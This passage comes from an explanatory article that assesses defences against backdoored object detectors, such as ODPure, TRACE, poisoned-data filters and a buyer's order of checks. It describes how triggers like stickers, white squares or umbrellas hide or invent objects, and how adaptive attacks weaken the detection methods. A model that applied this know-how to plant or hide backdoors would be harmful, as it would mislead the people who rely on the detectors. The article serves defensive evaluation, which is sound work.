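| Generation | YOLOv5 | 99.8 → 0.0 | 99.8 → 29.2 | 88.2 → 57.0 |
| Generation | Faster R-CNN | 95.4 → 0.0 | 97.6 → 12.0 | 92.6 → 51.2 |

ODPure's results against the chessboard trigger are impressive, especially for misclassification on YOLOv5, where mAP on triggered images rose from 0.4 to 52.0. But an attacker who knows about the defence can use a white square, which has no fine detail for ODPure to destroy. In Zeng and colleagues' tables, ODPure still cuts this trigger's success rate by between 22% and 56%, although they write that the cut is over 60%.

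Much of ODPure's protection comes from its repair step. Without it, the disappearance attack on YOLOv5 still succeeded 94.5% of the time, which may help explain why simple compression and blurring did so little against IAG. ODPure is also slow. It takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, so a minute of video at 30 frames a second would take seven and a half hours. It makes more sense for a developer who uses an open-vocabulary detector to label training data, where one card would take about 17 days to process 100,000 frames.

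ODPure needs only an image and a list of boxes, so it could run on Grounding DINO with few changes. The software would have to group boxes by the name in the prompt, because the sample script can label the same animal "dog" in one copy and "cat dog" in another. A more serious concern is that DiffBIR, which fills in missing detail using patterns learned from ordinary photographs, could redraw a rare part or an odd tool as something more familiar. People choose open-vocabulary detectors to find such unusual things. DiffBIR might also restore a trigger that is a real object, such as TrojanRobot's yellow CD.

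### Testing images for a trigger

TRACE uses two signs that an image contains a trigger. The first, which concerns false objects, is that a detector's confidence in a trigger barely depends on the surroundings, while its confidence in a real object partly does. TRACE faintly blends 30 different backgrounds into the image, measures how much each object's confidence varies, and treats very steady confidence as suspicious. Confidence in stop signs is also steady because they all look alike, so TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures of their class before counting them.

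The second indicator applies to triggers that make objects disappear. TRACE pastes a small stop sign at different places in the image. Near such a trigger, the detector's confidence in the stop sign also drops, and when the stop sign covers the trigger, the detector finds the hidden object again.

Across seven attacks on COCO, the average AUROC was 0.90 for YOLOv5, 0.85 for Faster R-CNN and 0.82 for DETR. The average was lower, at 0.75 to 0.82, for attacks triggered by a combination of ordinary objects. Zhang and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, which matter for video. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 2.6 million frames a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 26,000 false alarms a day.

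They also trained backdoors to evade TRACE and concluded that the method resists them because evasion weakens the attack. Their results don't fully support this. In one test with a moderate setting, TRACE's AUROC for a disappearance attack fell to 0.58, close to random guessing, while the trigger still worked 75% of the time.

To use TRACE on an open-vocabulary detector, the user would have to add "stop sign" to the prompt and collect reference pictures for every phrase. Adding "stop sign" might change the scores for the other phrases. TRACE also relies on stop signs being easy to detect anywhere in an image, which is likely for a detector trained on street scenes but less certain for one tuned to find shellfish.

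### What a trainer can check

Someone who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples that cause a backdoor, as well as for its effects. For image-caption pairs, filters such as DAO can remove most of these examples before training. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger–Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) describes another filter, built on CLIP. It learns to recognise triggers and objects separately, so it can find a known trigger on a kind of object it has not seen paired with that trigger. This would help against an attacker who reuses a familiar sticker, but a completely new trigger might get through. Stein and colleagues tested the filter on small classification images, which have no bounding boxes to tamper with.

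Detection data need a check on the annotations as well, because the umbrella attack deleted boxes without changing any images. A trainer could run a detector from another source over the training images and list the objects it finds confidently that have no annotation. If hundreds of the unannotated people were under umbrellas, a reviewer would probably notice. The list would also contain many accidental omissions, and the method depends on the second detector being clean.

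A trainer who finds poisoned examples can delete them and retrain from clean weights, but a buyer with only the finished model cannot.

Bob falls between the two. He owns the images, but they are clean in the TrAP attack. Alice creates the poisoned copies while she tunes the prompts, so filtering his data would find no poisoned images. He can remove that risk by doing the tuning himself.

### A sensible order of checks for a buyer

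If Bob does buy a tuned detector, he should start with the checks that take the least effort. None is a tested procedure for open-vocabulary detectors, and most can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger is in the image.

Bob should record who tuned the model, which public release they started from and what other data they used. He should download the base model himself, by exact version, and refuse custom code if a standard library can do the same job. These provenance checks take minutes and protect him against swapped files and impersonated publishers, but not against Alice, who can hide the backdoor while answering every other question truthfully.

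**Comparison with the original checkpoint.** If the weights match the public release, Alice did not change the base model, but her prompts may still contain a backdoor. If she fine-tuned the whole detector, the weights will differ whether or not she added a backdoor, so the comparison can't show whether there is one.

Bob can then run both versions on his own unlabelled footage and review the objects on which they disagree. The most useful are those that the original finds and the tuned version misses, because honest tuning should produce few of them. This could expose a trigger that occurs naturally, such as an umbrella. A special sticker will not be in his footage, so a clean result is little evidence against one. To catch the sticker, he would have to keep running both versions after deployment, which would take about twice the computation. The comparison would still miss a backdoor already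 in the public release.

Comparing the detector's outputs for "bus" and "a bus" needs no second model, but it catches only a backdoor tied to one wording. It would also miss TrojanRobot if the compromised module altered both names.

A second detector from a different family and publisher is the best protection against a backdoor in the public release. A trigger planted in one should have no effect on the other, unless they share the poisoned component or data. YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, for example, share much of their training data. An adversarial patch might also fool both detectors if the attacker optimised it against both.

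Ordinary detection errors limit this check. Suppose 1,000 people a day walk past a camera and each detector independently misses 5% of them. The two would disagree about 95 people a day, and an intruder with a trigger would add one more. A guard who spent ten seconds on each picture could review all 96 in 16 minutes. At a busy station with 100,000 people a day, the same review would take more than 26 hours. There, the operator could automatically accept any person that either detector finds, which would recover the intruder but also produce more false detections.

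For a high-risk use, Bob could also pay for a trigger search over his own class names, using the public release as the control. No other check here can reveal an unknown sticker before someone puts it in front of the camera. It is also the least ready to use, because someone would first have to adapt ODSCAN or a similar method to a detector that scores image regions against words.
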